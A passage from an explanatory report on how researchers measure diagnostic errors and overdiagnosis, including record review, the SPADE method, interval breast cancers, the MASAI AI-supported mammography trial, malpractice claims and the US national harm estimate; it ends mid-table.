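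The Swiss study by Marx and colleagues comes closest to measuring the error rate among ordinary medical inpatients. Two internists read records in random order from a pool of 3,557 adults admitted in 2022, stopping once they had found at least 50 patients with an error. In the 347 records they read, they found errors in 52 patients (15%) and harm in 43, even though the study was not limited to patients who had deteriorated.

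The 15% error rate may be somewhat too high. The reviewers counted missed opportunities even when nobody ever established the correct diagnosis, and only about half of the hospitals' patients give the general consent that the study required. Patients with psychiatric disorders, dementia or delirium, who had more errors, made up 42% of the sample but only 35% of eligible patients. Reweighting patients with and without these conditions to match their shares of eligible patients lowers the rate only to about 14%.

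The studies agree much more closely on serious harm. Five of the 347 Swiss patients (1.4%) suffered major harm from an error, compared with an estimated 1.1% in Boston. Five cases are too few for a precise rate, but the similarity fits Newman-Toker's argument that researchers have much more freedom in defining an error than in defining a death or a permanent disability.

### What triggers find and what they leave out

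Reading records at random is slow when most contain no error, so many researchers use triggers to find suspicious ones. Mahajan, White and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, tested three triggers at five US children's hospitals:

| Trigger | Records screened | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned return within 10 days, with admission | 1,996 | 60 (3.0%) |
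| Move to intensive care within 24 hours of admission | 829 | 16 (1.9%) |
| Death within 24 hours of arrival or admission | 112 | 0 |

A physician first looked quickly through each of the 2,937 records and dismissed 95% as very unlikely to contain an error, for example because a cold had simply progressed. Reviewers then applied the revised Safer Dx instrument to the other 151 and found errors in 76, just over half of which had harmed the child. Screening the records first made the detailed review efficient, but any errors in the dismissed records went uncounted. The share of records with errors ranged from 0.6% to 4.4% between hospitals, partly perhaps because some reviewers dismissed records more readily than others.

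More errors are missed in the records that no trigger flagged. The five departments handled about 388,000 visits a year, and the triggers flagged roughly 8,600, or 2%. The team screened only a random sample of the return visits. At the rates in the table, all the flagged records together would contain about 245 errors. Newman-Toker estimates that emergency departments make diagnostic errors in about 5% of visits, which would mean some 20,000 errors here. The 5% may not apply to children's hospitals, but even at a fifth of that rate, the triggers would miss more than nine errors in ten.

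Newman-Toker cites two studies from the same two hospitals. One used triggers and record review, while the other followed patients prospectively, including by telephone. The prospective study found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events and 27 times as many deaths from misdiagnosis.

Triggers miss so much because they depend on a bad outcome that the hospital can see. The man with supposed renal colic died at home before he could make a return visit, so only the trigger for deaths could have flagged him, and only if the hospital had learned of his death in time. Patients whose missed illness is mild are even less likely to set off a trigger. In one large emergency department study that Kwok and colleagues include, 2.3% of patients with unrecognised sepsis died, compared with 10.4% of those with recognised sepsis, so a review of deaths would have found few of the unrecognised cases.

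Dalal's team dealt with this by also sampling patients who met none of its risk criteria, among them the woman with the missed seizure. An invented example shows why such records matter. Of 1,000 patients, 100 deteriorate, and 20 of those have a diagnostic error. Among the other 900, 36 have one. A team that reviews 50 records from each group should find ten errors in the first and two in the second. Each reviewed record represents two patients in the first group and 18 in the second, so the estimate is 10 × 2 + 2 × 18 = 56 errors. Most of these errors are in patients who never deteriorated. But the estimate is fragile, because finding one more error in the second group would raise it to 74.

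Records with bad events are still the better place to look when the aim is to prevent serious harm. Medical Dialogues' *1 in 14 Patients Faces Harmful Diagnostic Errors in Hospitals* reports that Dalal's team found 78 errors in high-risk patients, 43 of which caused major or fatal harm, and six in low-risk patients, none of which did.

### How often reviewers agree

The two Swiss reviewers gave the same verdict on 86% of the records, but in most of these cases they agreed that there was no error. At least one reviewer suspected an error in 68 records, and both independently reported an error in only 18 of them. Marx and colleagues report a kappa of 0.43 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.84. Both measures adjust for the agreement expected by chance, which is about 76% as calculated for kappa and about 14% for AC1. Kappa can look unfairly low when errors are rare, but here it gives a better idea of how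 often the reviewers recognised the same errors.

Researchers usually deal with disagreement by adjudication, in which the reviewers discuss the case or ask others to decide. This greatly affected the Swiss result. The reviewers and two senior internists discussed the 48 records with different verdicts and classified 32 of them as errors. Nearly two-thirds of the errors therefore came out of these discussions. (The published breakdown adds up to 50 patients with errors, two fewer than the reported total.)

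In Boston, agreement between reviewers (kappa) was 0.52 before the panel review and 0.87 after it. Newman-Toker calls the second figure excellent, but reviewers who have discussed a case or received a panel's opinion are no longer independent. A second team would have to review the same records from the beginning to test whether adjudicated verdicts are reproducible. Reviewers can sometimes agree well without discussion. AHRQ cites a children's intensive care unit where reviewers using Safer Dx reached a kappa of 0.72.

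### Knowing how the case ended

Adjudication can't remove a bias that all the reviewers share. Robert Caplan and colleagues demonstrated one such bias in an experiment published in 1991. They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions that described identical care, but the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

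The experiment concerned anaesthesia rather than diagnosis, but reviewers of diagnostic errors can be biased in the same way. Auerbach's reviewers knew that every patient had died or needed intensive care. If this knowledge made them more critical, part of the 23% is due to outcome bias. Measuring how much would require showing other reviewers the same records with the outcomes removed or changed.

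Reviewers usually guard against outcome bias by reading the record in chronological order. The Swiss reviewers began with the information available at admission and worked forwards, so they could form a view before learning how the case ended. Dalal's reviewers were instructed to read the whole discharge summary first. This saves time and helps them recognise early clues, but it also reveals which clues turned out to matter. Even so, the Swiss study found more errors than Dalal's Boston study, so outcome bias is evidently not the main reason for the difference.

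Reading forwards does not fully remove hindsight, because reviewers still learn the outcome before they give their final verdict. Kwok and colleagues warn that retrospective reviews often identify earlier visits as missed opportunities without adequately considering whether anyone could have diagnosed sepsis at that stage. Newman-Toker proposes avoiding such judgements altogether by measuring deaths, disability and time to diagnosis, and calling a harm preventable only once a change in care has prevented it. This would remove the reviewer's hindsight, but it would also lose the detail about individual decisions that record review provides.

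### Errors that never reach the chart

A chart contains what clinicians noticed and believed. Reviewers can find an error if the chart also contains facts that contradict those beliefs. In another of Dalal's cases, a man with heart failure arrived with low blood pressure, swollen legs and cool limbs, and his blood tests suggested poor circulation. A cardiologist wrote that he was "well-perfused" (enough blood was reaching his tissues), and the team treated him for an infection. Four days later his heart stopped, and he eventually died. The reviewers could see that the cardiologist's opinion did not fit the examination and blood tests. If nobody had recorded the cool limbs or ordered those tests, the opinion would have looked much more reasonable.

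Many errors leave no such contradiction. The autopsy studies showed that reviewers who rely on charts alone can miss most of the major errors that pathologists find. Newman-Toker describes a study in which actors posed as patients without the doctors' knowledge. The charts revealed only 5% of the costs of inappropriate tests and treatments that the actors' visits had uncovered. He also cites a trial in which doctors misdiagnosed more than 90% of patients with a common, harmless type of vertigo. Record reviews probably miss most such cases because the charts lack the evidence to identify them.

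Gaps in the records affect the causes that reviewers report as well as the error rate. Marx and colleagues could identify a contributing factor only if someone had documented it. Reviewers can see a delayed test from its time stamp, but the record usually doesn't show that a doctor failed to ask a question. DEER counts therefore probably understate failures in taking the history.

### Language models as reviewers

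Khan and colleagues find that Safer Dx and DEER remain largely confined to research and academic hospitals, because record review takes a lot of time and requires clinical skill. Language models could change this by reading every record, including the many that no trigger flags. They can already diagnose quite well from records. Marx and colleagues cite a retrospective study in which GPT-4, now an old model, was more accurate than emergency physicians. But finding diagnostic errors is a different task, because the model must judge what the doctors could have known at each stage.

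Anyone who tests a model on that task also needs a reference standard, and a single human reviewer is a poor one. Most of the Swiss errors were missed by at least one of the two reviewers when they worked alone. Researchers who compared a model with one reviewer could therefore mark it wrong for finding an error that the full team would later confirm. Comparing the model with adjudicated verdicts is fairer, provided that the test includes a realistic proportion of records without a bad event. Otherwise, the share of the model's alarms that are false will look too low, as happened when a third of the Safer Dx test records contained errors.

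A model that reads only the chart also has the same blind spots as a human reviewer. When the woman with the missed seizure was discharged, her chart included a report that the EEG showed no sign of epilepsy. A model could have flagged that the family's description suggested a seizure, but it could not have detected that the report was wrong without the EEG itself or the record of her return the next day.

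## Following patients after the diagnosis

Neurologists looked at the EEG of the woman with the missed seizure again and changed their minds only after she came back to hospital the next day. Researchers who follow enough patients can count later events like her return and estimate how often the original diagnoses were wrong, without rereading every chart.

### Pairing a symptom with a disease

*Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)* (Liberman and Newman-Toker, 2018) describes a way to do this with large databases of bills, insurance claims or electronic records. SPADE pairs a common symptom that is usually harmless with a dangerous disease that sometimes causes it. The main example is dizziness and stroke. Most dizziness comes from the inner ear or from general medical problems such as low blood pressure, but it can also come from a minor stroke or a transient ischaemic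 attack (TIA), a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. The risk of a major stroke is high in the month after either one and tapers off by 90 days. If a doctor sends a patient home with a diagnosis of benign dizziness and the patient has a stroke a week later, a minor stroke or TIA may well have caused the dizziness.

In any one patient, a serious disease found after a benign diagnosis could be a coincidence rather than a sign of a missed diagnosis. SPADE (Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error) therefore looks both forward from the symptom and back from the disease, and compares each result with a control.

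| Direction | Starting group | What researchers count | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look back | Patients in hospital with a stroke | Recent emergency visits that ended with a diagnosis of benign dizziness | Visits for back or abdominal pain |
| Look forward | Patients sent home with benign dizziness | Hospital admissions for stroke in the following weeks | Admissions for heart attack |

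In a look-back analysis of about 190,000 stroke patients, visits for dizziness clustered in the two weeks before the stroke, while visits for back and abdominal pain did not. In a look-forward analysis of about 30,000 dizzy patients, strokes were more common soon after the visit, but heart attacks were not. If the strokes simply reflected poor general health, heart attacks should have become more common too.

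The last step is to subtract the strokes that would have happened anyway. In an invented example, doctors send 1,000 patients home with benign dizziness, and six have a stroke within 30 days. In a similar group without dizziness, one person would have had a stroke in that time:

excess strokes = 6 − 1 = 5

The doctors therefore probably missed about five warnings, though nobody can tell which five of the six patients had one. They probably also missed others that were not followed by a stroke. Fewer than 20% of people with a TIA or minor stroke have a major stroke within 90 days, so Liberman and Newman-Toker expect at least five times as many errors as harms. In this example, that means at least 25 missed warnings, of which at least 20 are not counted.

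SPADE uses some of the same events as triggers, but a trigger flags an individual record for review, while SPADE only estimates a rate. SPADE therefore avoids reviewers' hindsight bias but can't show whether a doctor could have recognised the stroke at the first visit.

### Dizziness and stroke in practice

In *Stroke hospitalization after misdiagnosis of "benign dizziness" is lower in specialty care*, Chang, Bery and colleagues used the look-forward method on 144,355 clinic patients in a national health insurance database. Internists and family doctors had diagnosed 117,117 of them, and neurologists or ear, nose and throat specialists had diagnosed the rest. The researchers matched the two groups for baseline stroke risk and counted the excess strokes in the first 30 days. They found 24.9 per 10,000 visits in general care (95% confidence interval 18.6 to 31.2), or about one in 400, and 10.6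 per 10,000 in specialty care (6.3 to 14.9), or about one in 940.

The groups' long-term stroke risk did not differ significantly, so the general-care patients were apparently not just more prone to strokes. Chang and colleagues reasonably attribute the early difference to misdiagnosis, but the two kinds of doctor may also see different kinds of dizziness. Sudden dizziness is more likely than long-lasting dizziness to come from a stroke, and people with sudden dizziness may go to a family doctor while those who have been dizzy for months wait for a specialist.

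Strokes were rarer still in a study at 13 Kaiser Permanente medical centres in Southern California. Kerber, Sangha and colleagues followed 77,315 adults who went home after an emergency visit for dizziness (*Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge*, 2026). Within 30 days, 94 of them (12 per 10,000) were admitted to hospital with a stroke, and 33 of those 94 died or went on to a care facility or hospice.

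Kerber and colleagues argue that doctors missed only some of these 94 strokes. Strokes that cause dizziness usually affect the cerebellum or brainstem, at the back of the skull, but only 40% of the patients had damage there. High blood pressure or diabetes can also cause dizziness one week and a first stroke in another, so some patients may have had no stroke to find at the first visit.

The study had no comparison group, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the excess strokes. There were 68 strokes in the first 14 days and 26 in the next 16. If the later rate of about 1.6 strokes a day was the patients' normal risk, about 49 strokes would have happened in 30 days anyway. That leaves an excess of about 45, or six per 10,000 patients. The true excess is larger if some of the later strokes also followed missed warnings, but it could be smaller if dizzy patients' general health also raises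 their risk in the first weeks. *Characteristics and risk of stroke in emergency department patients with acute dizziness* reports that dizzy patients had a higher stroke risk than a comparison group and that the difference narrowed only gradually over the following year, whereas missed warnings alone should produce most of their excess within weeks.

These low rates are only just compatible with a 2022 report for AHRQ, which roughly estimated that doctors initially miss up to 40% of strokes in patients with dizziness. Kerber and colleagues consider that figure misleading for setting priorities, because it starts from the people who had strokes and leaves out the many dizzy patients who did not. Strokes account for 3–5% of dizziness cases in emergency departments. At 3%, 10,000 dizzy patients would include 300 with strokes, and a 40% miss rate would mean 120 missed strokes. Kerber's team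 found only 12 later admissions per 10,000 patients, so at least nine in ten patients with a missed stroke would have to go the next month without another stroke, which is possible because few minor strokes lead to a major one.

Nobody has validated SPADE against an independent reference standard. Liberman and Newman-Toker suggest that the most convincing test would be to improve diagnosis and see whether the excess strokes decline. But Kerber and colleagues calculate that a study would need more than 200,000 dizziness visits to detect even a halving of fatal or disabling strokes.

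### Errors without a later event

SPADE can detect an error only if the diagnosis changes between two separate visits. Dhaliwal and Shojania (2018), in *The data of diagnostic error*, give the example of a patient who is admitted to hospital after fainting, which doctors blame on fluid loss. Days later, during the same stay, they discover a dangerous heart rhythm. The database contains one hospital stay with the correct final diagnosis, so SPADE cannot detect the delay.

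The method also needs a disease that gets worse soon after the doctor misses it. Untreated diabetes does its damage over years, so events do not cluster soon after the first visit. Cancer and tuberculosis often begin with vague symptoms and develop over months, and finding missed cases requires a more complicated analysis of visits and tests.

Patients who go to another hospital are a bigger problem, because they may do so precisely when the first diagnosis was wrong. In a study of five health systems, 25% of patients who returned to an emergency department went to a different system. Among patients with a missed subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), 37% went to another hospital. Kerber and colleagues could follow such patients because Kaiser Permanente also insures them and receives bills from outside hospitals. Without those bills, the study would have missed 20 of the 94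 strokes, including 11 of the 33 that ended in death or disability.

A wrong diagnosis followed by recovery leaves even less evidence. A patient with pneumonia who gets better on an antibiotic meant for bronchitis has no reason to return, and a database shows one visit, one diagnosis and no complications. Researchers can find some of these errors by re-examining patients whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness* compared the emergency department's diagnosis with the diagnosis at a follow-up examination in 662 patients. The diagnosis changed in 31.4% of them, and the error rate was 18.0% when patients with unknown causes were left out. At least five patients with an inner-ear diagnosis turned out to have had a stroke or TIA.

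The 18% is far above any rate from SPADE, largely because it includes errors that did no serious harm, such as mistaking one inner-ear disorder for another. Even after follow-up examinations, the cause was still unclear in 104 patients. These examinations also require an appointment for every patient, whereas SPADE uses data that hospitals and insurers already collect.

Dhaliwal and Shojania recommend that doctors also track their own patients and find out how each case ended. SPADE can't provide this feedback, because it needs about 5,000 to 50,000 visits to produce a reliable rate. A doctor's own list is far too short for statistics, but it can reveal a particular mistake, such as giving too much weight to the absence of fever in an elderly patient with back pain.

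### Cancers between two screenings

Screening programmes follow people up by inviting them back every few years. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screening test and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, found that most programmes offering mammograms every two years reported between 8.4 and 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screenings. These made up roughly 17–30% of all breast cancers in the women screened.

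An interval cancer doesn't prove that the radiologist made a mistake, because the tumour may have grown since the mammogram. In the Irish programme, there were 5.8 interval cancers per 10,000 screenings in the first year after a negative mammogram and 13.4 in the second. To separate new cancers from missed ones, radiologists go back to the earlier images. Panels in Spain sorted 1,012 interval cancers this way:

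| Category | What the mammograms show | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True interval cancer | Nothing at screening, but a visible tumour at diagnosis | 48.2% |
| Missed | A visible sign at screening that should have led to further tests | 23.2% |
| Minimal signs | Something at screening too subtle to count as a miss | 17.2% |
| Occult | Nothing visible even at diagnosis | 11.3% |

Other reviews also put the missed share at about 20–25%. The share depends heavily on how reviewers distinguish a miss from a minimal sign. If the Spanish panels had counted minimal signs as misses, their share would have been 40% instead of 23%. According to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, up to half of cancers in screened women have some visible finding on earlier mammograms, including findings that looked harmless.

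The missed cancers seem especially dangerous. In a Welsh study, 55% of women with a missed interval cancer were alive after ten years, compared with 77.5% of those with a true interval cancer and 81.6% of those whose cancer was found at screening.

The share of interval cancers judged missed also depends on whether the reviewers know where the tumour later appeared. RADPEER has the same hindsight problem. Houssami and Hunter describe a pilot study in which some reviewers knew they were looking at interval cancers, while others read the same mammograms mixed into their routine work. The informed reviewers called some of these images abnormal more often.

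Researchers have several ways to limit this hindsight bias. In *Interval breast cancers in screening*, Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues (2007) had six radiologists read 20 mammograms from women with interval cancers mixed with 80 negative ones. This hid which women had cancer, but radiologists who expect many cancers may be more suspicious than in screening, where usually fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists examined the screening images before seeing the mammogram that showed the tumour.

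*Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes a design that combines blind and informed review. Five radiologists first read 110 negative examinations of women later diagnosed with cancer, without knowing the outcome. All five called 53 of the examinations normal, and these counted as true negatives. The radiologists then discussed the other 57 while viewing the later images. An examination could therefore be classed as a "miss" only if at least one radiologist had found it suspicious before learning the outcome.

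The effect of blinding is harder to see when comparing whole studies. A blind review in Milan classified 22% of interval cancers as missed, and the informed Norwegian review in *True and missed interval cancer* classified 24%. The programmes and the definitions of a miss also differed, so the similar percentages don't show that hindsight has no effect. A fair test requires informed and blind reviewers to read the same images.

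### The MASAI trial

If a new way of reading mammograms finds more of the cancers that would soon cause symptoms, fewer interval cancers should follow. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used the interval cancer rate as its main outcome. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with AI, not AI on its own.

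| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers of aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |

The AI-supported method was non-inferior, meaning its interval cancer rate did not exceed the standard rate by more than a preset margin. It also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% without increasing false positives, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

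The university's headline, "fewer missed cancer cases", overstates the result. There were 12% fewer interval cancers, but a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 34% fewer to 19% more. The difference in aggressive subtypes could also be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), say the trial was not large enough to show superiority. The results are good evidence that AI can replace much of the second reading without letting noticeably more cancers through, and weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

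### Overdiagnosis

Follow-up can expose a missed cancer because the patient eventually falls ill, but no later event reveals that a patient was overdiagnosed. Suppose a scan finds a small cancer that would never have caused symptoms, a biopsy confirms it, a surgeon removes it, and the patient lives another 30 years. Everyone involved counts the case as a cure, even though the treatment was unnecessary and may have done as much harm as an error.

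Overdiagnosis makes survival rates look better. In an invented example, 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 40 die of it within five years, so five-year survival is 60%. Doctors then start scanning healthy people and find another 900 cancers, all harmless. There are now 1,000 patients and still 40 deaths, so survival has risen to 96% although nobody lives longer.

Something similar happened in South Korea, where many clinics began to offer cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid alongside a national cancer screening programme. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014) that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times that in 1993, while the death rate barely changed. More than 40,000 people received the diagnosis in 2011, but only 300 to 400 a year died of it. Most patients had surgery, which can damage the vocal cords and often means taking thyroid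 hormones for life.

A real epidemic could have produced the same figures only if treatment had improved just enough to offset it, which is hard to believe for a 15-fold increase. Autopsies also commonly find small thyroid cancers in people who died of something else, so there were many harmless tumours for the scans to detect. In 2014 a group of Korean doctors publicly advised against the scans, and thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

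Randomised screening trials provide a better comparison, because the two groups should develop about the same number of cancers. The screened group has more diagnoses at first, since screening finds tumours early. Once screening stops, the other group should catch up as its tumours start to cause symptoms. If a gap remains after many years, it is probably due to overdiagnosis.

In a Canadian trial of almost 90,000 women, doctors diagnosed 666 breast cancers in the mammography group during the screening period and 524 in the control group, a difference of 142. Miller and colleagues (2014) found that an excess of 106 remained after 15 years. They divided that excess by the 484 invasive cancers that mammography had detected and estimated overdiagnosis at 22%. Dividing 106 by all 666 cancers in the mammography group gives 16%.

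Researchers have long disagreed about how common overdiagnosis is, partly because they use different denominators. In 2012 an independent UK panel estimated from three trials of breast screening that overdiagnosed cancers made up 11% of those found from the start of screening to the end of follow-up, but 19% of those found during the screening period.

Researchers also disagree about how long to wait. In the US National Lung Screening Trial, the CT group had 1,089 lung cancers after about six years, and the chest X-ray group had 969. The difference of 120 suggested that 18% of the cancers found by CT were overdiagnosed. After about 11 years the totals were 1,701 and 1,681, and the estimate fell to 3%.

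Estimates from national statistics vary even more, because researchers have to guess how many cancers there would have been without screening. Bleyer and Welch (2012) concluded that 31% of breast cancers diagnosed in the United States in 2008 were overdiagnosed. In the same year, Puliti and colleagues reviewed European studies and considered 1–10% most plausible. The trials need less guesswork, but they tested older equipment, and some women in the control groups had mammograms elsewhere, which could have hidden some of the excess. Breast screening clearly causes overdiagnosis, but the amount remains uncertain by a factor of several.

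The MASAI results leave the same question open. An earlier paper from the trial counted 338 cancers found by AI-supported screening and 262 by standard screening. Adding the interval cancers gives the sensitivity of each method:

AI-supported: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

standard: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening would probably have found some of the other 65 in a later round, and finding them earlier could be a benefit. Others may never have caused harm, yet the formula counts them all as successes. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow both groups through several more rounds while the control group continued with standard screening. That may be difficult, because many Swedish regions have already begun introducing AI-supported screening.

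## Malpractice claims and the national estimates built on them

The databases behind SPADE include patients whether or not anyone suspects a mistake, but a malpractice claim begins only when a patient or relative believes that a doctor made one and demands compensation. The insurer then builds a file on the case, usually far more detailed than a medical record. Researchers have used these files to find out which missed diagnoses do the most harm and why they happen. One team also used them as the first step towards estimating how many Americans die or become disabled after a diagnostic error.

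### From error to claim

Few errors lead to a claim. If the man with supposed renal colic had recovered from his ulcer, his family would have had little to sue over, and a lawyer working for a share of the compensation would probably have declined the case. Without the autopsy, his mother might never have doubted the diagnosis. Even with the autopsy report, she would have had to decide to sue, find a lawyer who expected to win, and file a claim before the insurer's staff could read the file and code it as a diagnostic error.

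The Harvard Medical Practice Study, a large review of hospital records from New York State, showed that patients injured by negligent care rarely filed malpractice claims. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records of about 31,000 patients hospitalised in 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Reviewers had judged that negligent care injured 280 of these patients, of whom only eight had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the rate was 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0% to 3.2%).

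New York had an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries. That ratio is much higher than the weighted figure, but it counts all claims, and most claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries. *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, reports that the reviewers found no injury in 26 of the 51 claims and injury from malpractice in only nine. If the same proportion held statewide, about 630 claims would have come from the 27,179 negligent injuries, a rate of 2.3%, which is close to the weighted figure.

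The 1.5% figure covers every kind of negligence and is based on eight people, so the rate for diagnostic errors alone could be different. Leape (1991) reported that reviewers in the same study attributed 75% of diagnostic injuries to negligence, compared with 17% of injuries during surgery. Patients' failure to sue therefore can't be explained by diagnostic injuries being mostly excusable.

### Claims without an error

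A claim also doesn't prove that there was an error. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) describes how trained physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers, spending an average of 1.6 hours on each file. They found no injury in 37 claims. Of the 1,404 claims that involved an injury and that they could judge, they found no error in 515, or 37%. The share was the same for claims about a missed or delayed diagnosis.

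| Reviewers' verdict | Insurer paid | Insurer did not pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error | 653 | 236 |
| No error | 145 | 370 |

Payment is therefore a better sign of an error than the claim itself, but it is still a rough one. A researcher who counted only paid claims as errors would miss 27% of the errors the reviewers found, and 18% of the claims counted would involve no error.

The reviewers' judgments were least reliable for diagnosis. When a second physician independently reviewed a tenth of the files, agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for surgery but 0.42 for diagnosis, about the same as for the Swiss record reviewers. The reviewers also knew whether the insurer had paid, because nobody could remove this information from the files. Studdert and colleagues think this may have inflated the share of claims judged to involve no error, since reviewers could have taken a refusal to pay as a sign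 that the care was sound.

Claims also closed an average of five years after the injury, so a study of closed claims describes how doctors diagnosed patients years earlier.

### What the files contain

The largest recent analysis, *Serious misdiagnosis-related harms in malpractice claims* (Newman-Toker, Schaffer and colleagues, 2019), uses 55,377 cases closed between 2006 and 2015, from a database that the Boston malpractice insurer CRICO compiles from insurers across the United States. Diagnostic errors accounted for 21% of all cases, behind surgical and medical treatment. Among the 21,743 cases in which a patient died or suffered a serious permanent disability, diagnostic errors were the largest category, with 7,379 cases (34%).

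Experienced nurses code each case from the complete file, which includes medical records, depositions and court proceedings. They record the first diagnosis, the final one, the severity of the harm and the factors that contributed to it, then summarize the event. A deposition can show that a doctor never asked about a symptom, which a chart usually can't.

In serious cases where coders found any contributing factors, they found an average of 3.7. Clinical judgement was a factor in 85.7% of these cases, communication in 34.9%, and clinical systems, such as the handling of test results, in 22.0%. The most common specific failure was not ordering a test, or ordering it too late. Causes varied by disease. In 15.6% of the cancer cases, a patient never received a test result or nobody followed up a new finding, compared with 3.8% of the vascular cases.

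Unlike autopsies, claims also cover people who survive. Nearly half of the serious cases involved disability rather than death. Missed strokes led to disability almost twice as often as death, and missed spinal abscesses four times as often.

Some of the 7,379 serious diagnostic cases in the database would probably not have counted as errors in Studdert's review. The database includes unpaid claims, and only 41% of these cases ended in a payment. Coders found at least one problem with the care in 97.5% of the 7,379 cases, whereas Studdert's physicians found no error in 37% of diagnosis claims. The coders listed anything that may have contributed to a delay, while the physicians judged whether an error had caused the injury.

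Diagnostic errors were the most common subject of serious claims in the study, at 34%, but this does not show that they cause more serious harm than other medical errors. They could rank first partly because a missed diagnosis is easier to prove than some other mistakes. Yet a press release from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, *One in Three Malpractice Cases with Serious Patient Harms* (2019), called misdiagnosis the number one cause of serious harms among medical errors. The society had funded the study, and Newman-Toker was the society's president.

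### Why claims can't give a rate

The mix of diseases suggests that how easily an error can be proved affects which errors lead to malpractice claims. Cancers made up 37.8% of the diagnostic cases with serious harm, vascular events such as strokes and heart attacks 22.8%, and infections 13.5%. To check whether this mix matches ordinary practice, Newman-Toker and colleagues compared it with errors found outside malpractice claims. For serious harm, they could use only two surveys in which doctors described errors they remembered, including the survey by Schiff and colleagues.

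| Missed disease | Serious claims (7,379) | Serious errors in two surveys (207) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| Vascular events | 22.8% | 32.9% |
| Infections | 13.5% | 17.4% |
| Other | 25.9% | 24.2% |

The gap was wider among deaths, with cancers accounting for 29% of those in claims and 8% of those in autopsy studies. Most of the autopsy studies came from intensive care units, where fewer patients die of cancer, so that comparison exaggerates the difference. Newman-Toker and colleagues suggest that cancers make up a larger share of claims because an old X-ray showing a missed tumour is good evidence in court, and because a slow disease gives doctors more chances to miss it.

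Bias within a category can be even larger. By the team's later estimate, missed strokes seriously harm about nine times as many people as missed heart attacks, but the database contains 424 serious claims for strokes and 367 for heart attacks. In the supplement to that estimate, Newman-Toker (2023) suggests that the legal standard of accuracy may be higher for diagnosing heart attacks.

Researchers can't calculate the number of diagnostic errors from the number of malpractice claims. The chance that an error leads to a claim depends on the disease, the severity of the harm and the evidence available, and researchers don't know most of these chances. If they knew that exactly 1.5% of negligent injuries led to a claim, they could multiply the claims that involved negligence by about 67 to get the total number of negligent injuries. A count of claims also can't give an error rate, because it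 leaves out the patients whose diagnoses were correct.

### From claims to 795,000 people

Newman-Toker's team therefore used claims mainly to choose diseases to study. It picked the five cancers, five vascular events and five infections that appeared most often in serious claims, and looked for better evidence on how often doctors miss them.

In the second phase, *Rate of diagnostic errors and serious misdiagnosis-related harms for major vascular events* (Newman-Toker, Wang and Zhu, 2020) drew on 28 studies with more than 91,000 patients. The estimated error rate ranged from 2.2% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses, with a median of 13.6%. These studies started from patients who had the disease, so they provide the denominator that malpractice claims lack.

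The third phase is the source of the widely quoted national figure. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, multiplied updated error rates by the number of new cases each year. They took strokes and other acute diseases from a national sample of hospital stays, and cancers from registries. The calculation for stroke looks like this:

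952,000 strokes × 17.5% missed or delayed = about 167,000 errors

167,000 errors × 56% with serious harm = about 94,000 people

The 56% is based on five clinical studies and on malpractice claims. In the studies, 374 of 1,216 diagnostic errors, or 31%, led to death or permanent disability. The team then adjusted this general risk for each disease according to how severe the harm was in malpractice claims, so a missed stroke counts as more dangerous than the average error.

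The same calculation for all 15 diseases gives 403,000 people. For other cancers, vascular events and infections, the team had no specific error rates and used the average for each category, which adds another 200,000. The last two steps extend the total to all other diseases and separate deaths from disabilities:

603,000 / 0.758 = about 795,000 people with serious harm

795,000 × 0.467 = about 371,000 deaths

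The other 424,000 people are permanently disabled. The divisor, 0.758, is the share of the two surveys' serious errors that involved cancers, vascular events or infections. It rests on 207 errors that doctors recalled. The total would be 928,000 if the true share were 65%, and 709,000 if it were 85%.

About half of the total, 392,000 people, comes from diseases whose error rates the team did not estimate individually. The main analysis counted a disease if it was listed first or second among the diagnoses in a hospital record. Counting only the first diagnosis lowers the total by 30%, which puts it below the team's plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. The other totals in the table below come from repeating the calculation with the lower ends of the paper's ranges.

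| Change to the calculation | People with serious harm |
| --- | --- |
| None | 795,000 |
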